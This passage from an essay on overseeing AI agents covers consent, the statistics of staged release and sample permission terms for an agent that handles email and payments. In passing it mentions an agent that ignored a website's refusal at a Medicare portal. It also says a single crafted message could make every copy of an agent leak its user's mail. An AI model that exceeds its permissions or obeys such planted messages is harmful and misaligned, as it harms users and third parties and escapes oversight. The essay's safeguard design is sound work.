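Many of these conditions would be familiar to a research ethics committee. The ones about lock-in and resilience are newer, and they matter a great deal for agents because organizations can come to depend on an agent in a way that a drug trial seldom causes. Suppose a benefits office gives its claims to an agent and dismisses the clerks who knew how to process them by hand. The office can still switch the agent off, but nobody will dare to do it if thousands of people would then go unpaid.

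The framework uses democratic approval to cover people who were never asked for their consent. Van de Poel calls this a form of collective consent, but it is really a public decision, as is "community consent" to pig-organ transplants. He is aware that a majority could sacrifice a few people for the common good, and the framework includes conditions on influence, withdrawal and fairness to prevent this.

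The framework does not specify how much containment is reasonable or which body has enough democratic legitimacy. It is also hard to see how a bystander could withdraw, since she can stop using her own agent but cannot stop other people from using theirs. Website operators can refuse agents, but that works only if the agents comply, and the agent at the Medicare portal did not.

Another worry is that full review of every agent would be slow. *Ethical procedures for responsible experimental evaluation of AI-based education interventions* (Dekker, Bredeweg and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to reduce the delay. The researchers worked with van de Poel to turn the conditions into procedures for AI in schools, and they make the scrutiny depend on how much the software does by itself. Developers would start with small tests in controlled settings and move on to larger trials in real schools. The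 researchers recommend these steps at the three lower levels of automation and would require them at the three higher ones, where teachers begin to hand over oversight.

The same principle suits agents that work for private users. A regulator could let a tool that only drafts emails launch after ordinary testing, because a person still decides whether to send them, and require outside approval for a tool that sends emails itself.

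### What a clean record proves

Suppose a company is testing an agent that handles email and small payments. It defines serious harm as a payment above the agent's limit, a leak of a private message, or damage to someone else's system. The company lets a few people use the agent for a month, finds no serious harm, and wants to know how many people to admit next.

If each user independently has a probability p of causing or suffering a serious harm during the month, the chance that n users have none is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would occur only one time in twenty:

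(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

The last column below shows how many harms the company should expect in the next stage if the true rate is as high as this bound.

| Users with no serious harm | 95% upper bound on the monthly rate | Size of next stage | Harms expected at the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 39% | 30 | 12 |
| 30 | 9.5% | 300 | 29 |
| 300 | 1% | 3,000 | 30 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 30,000 | 30 |

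For all but the smallest groups, the bound is close to 3 ÷ n. A company that multiplies its users by ten after a month with no observed harm accepts that about 30 people might be harmed the next month, however many users it already has. Doubling the number of users would make the figure about six, and going straight from 6 users to 300 would make it 118. The true rate is probably well below the bound, but the company has not yet shown this.

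The calculation assumes that users are independent, like patients who take the same drug but have different bodies. Users of an agent share one model, so a single trick may work on all of them. Suppose the real danger is that, in any given month, somebody discovers a message that makes every copy of the agent leak its user's mail. A clean month with 3,000 users is then only one observation. Even after 12 clean months, the upper bound on the monthly chance of such an attack is

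1 − 0.05^(1/12) ≈ 22%,

and adding another million users would not lower it. Attackers may also ignore an agent with 300 users and start work on it when it has three million.

Updates also weaken the evidence. If 2,700 people tested the old version and 300 tested the new one, the company cannot simply claim 3,000 clean records. Results from the old version are still some evidence if the change was small. But if the update might affect the kind of harm being measured, the cautious upper bound on the new version's risk is 1%, ten times the 0.1% bound from 3,000 clean records.

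Small trials usually miss rare harms, which can be the most costly. Suppose one user in 100,000 suffers a failure each month that costs other people $5 million. The average cost is $50 per user, but a trial with 3,000 users has a 97% chance of having no such failure in a month. The same trial would probably reveal a fault that costs $20 and affects one user in 1,000, even though its average cost is only two cents per user.

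This also assumes that the company notices every harm. If it detects only half of them, the true upper bound after 3,000 records with no detected harm is about 0.2%. A user may never learn that her agent forwarded a private message, so the company should examine a sample of the agent's actions and give outsiders a way to complain.

Staged release is still well worth doing because, like sentinel dosing, it can reveal common failures while few people are exposed to them. For shared and rare failures, the company needs limits that apply no matter how many people use the agent.

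### Terms for an agent that handles email and small payments

In this hypothetical example, the company has reached the 3,000-user stage and wants to offer the agent to the public. The permissions below vary with how bad a mistake could be and whether the user could undo it. The amounts are illustrative.

| Action | Permission |
|---|---|
| Sort and summarise email; draft replies | General consent at installation |
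| Send a routine reply to an existing contact | Separate consent, with ten minutes to cancel each message |
| Write to a new person, attach a file or forward someone else's message | Ask every time |
| Pay an approved shop or person up to $25 | General consent, up to $100 a month |
| Make any other payment or start a subscription | Ask every time |
| Change passwords, run downloaded code or get round a refusal | Blocked |

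The limits should hold even if the agent disobeys its instructions. An agent that has been tricked may ignore an instruction not to spend more than $100, but it can't spend more than the balance on a $100 prepaid card. The email service could also hold every message with an attachment until the user approves it. Gabriel and colleagues suggest as a starting point that agents should do nothing that would be illegal for their users. That is a sensible minimum, but many harmful emails are legal.

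A short notice could give users the main facts before they agree:

> This agent will read your email. If you allow it, it can also send routine replies and spend up to $100 a month without asking you each time. You will not know in advance exactly what it will write or buy. People have tricked similar agents into revealing private messages, and this one may also fail in ways nobody has seen. The company found no serious harm in a one-month trial of this version with 3,000 users. Serious harm could still happen to 1 user in 1,000 each month, or to more if one attack affects many people at once.

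This notice names a known danger and gives the size of the trial, unlike a bare warning about unknown risks. Before turning on automatic replies or payments, the user would answer two questions, such as how much the agent can spend and whether she can recall a sent message. This follows Bromwich and Rid's view that the consent process should become more rigorous as the risk rises.

Her consent would last for six months, or until there was an important change, such as a new model, a new power or a serious incident. A corrected spelling error would not count. The company would have an interest in calling every change minor, so an independent reviewer should decide doubtful cases. The same reviewer would have to approve each increase in the number of users, and could order the company to stop.

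If the agent might have caused a serious harm, the company would suspend the function involved before its next use, without waiting for proof, and then tell users what it knew. The suspension has to come first because an agent may act again within seconds, whereas in Rennes the other volunteers needed to be told before the next morning's dose.

To leave, the user would press one button that disconnects her email, cancels the card and stops any scheduled tasks. She would get a list of everything the agent had sent and bought, so she could correct any mistakes that could still be fixed. The company would delete its copies of her mail, except records it needed to investigate a harm.

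The company would also promise to pay users and non-users for losses when the agent exceeded its permissions, without making them prove negligence. It would hold insurance in case it went bankrupt. A user who approved a payment after seeing the correct amount would normally bear that cost herself.

A user's correspondents need protection even if the agent never makes a mistake. A friend who wrote to her about an illness did not agree to let an AI company keep the letter. The company should therefore use other people's messages only for the user's tasks, and should not train models on them without the writers' permission. Messages that the agent sends by itself would carry a label and an address for complaints, so that even people who have never installed the agent could get a person to investigate.

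In this design, financial harm is much easier to limit than harm from email. The card caps the user's losses at $100 a month, but one reply to an existing contact could disclose a secret that gets somebody fired. The company should therefore introduce automatic replies last, to a few users at a time, and leave them off if it cannot make leaks rare enough. Even without them, users would have an agent that drafts their messages and pays small bills.
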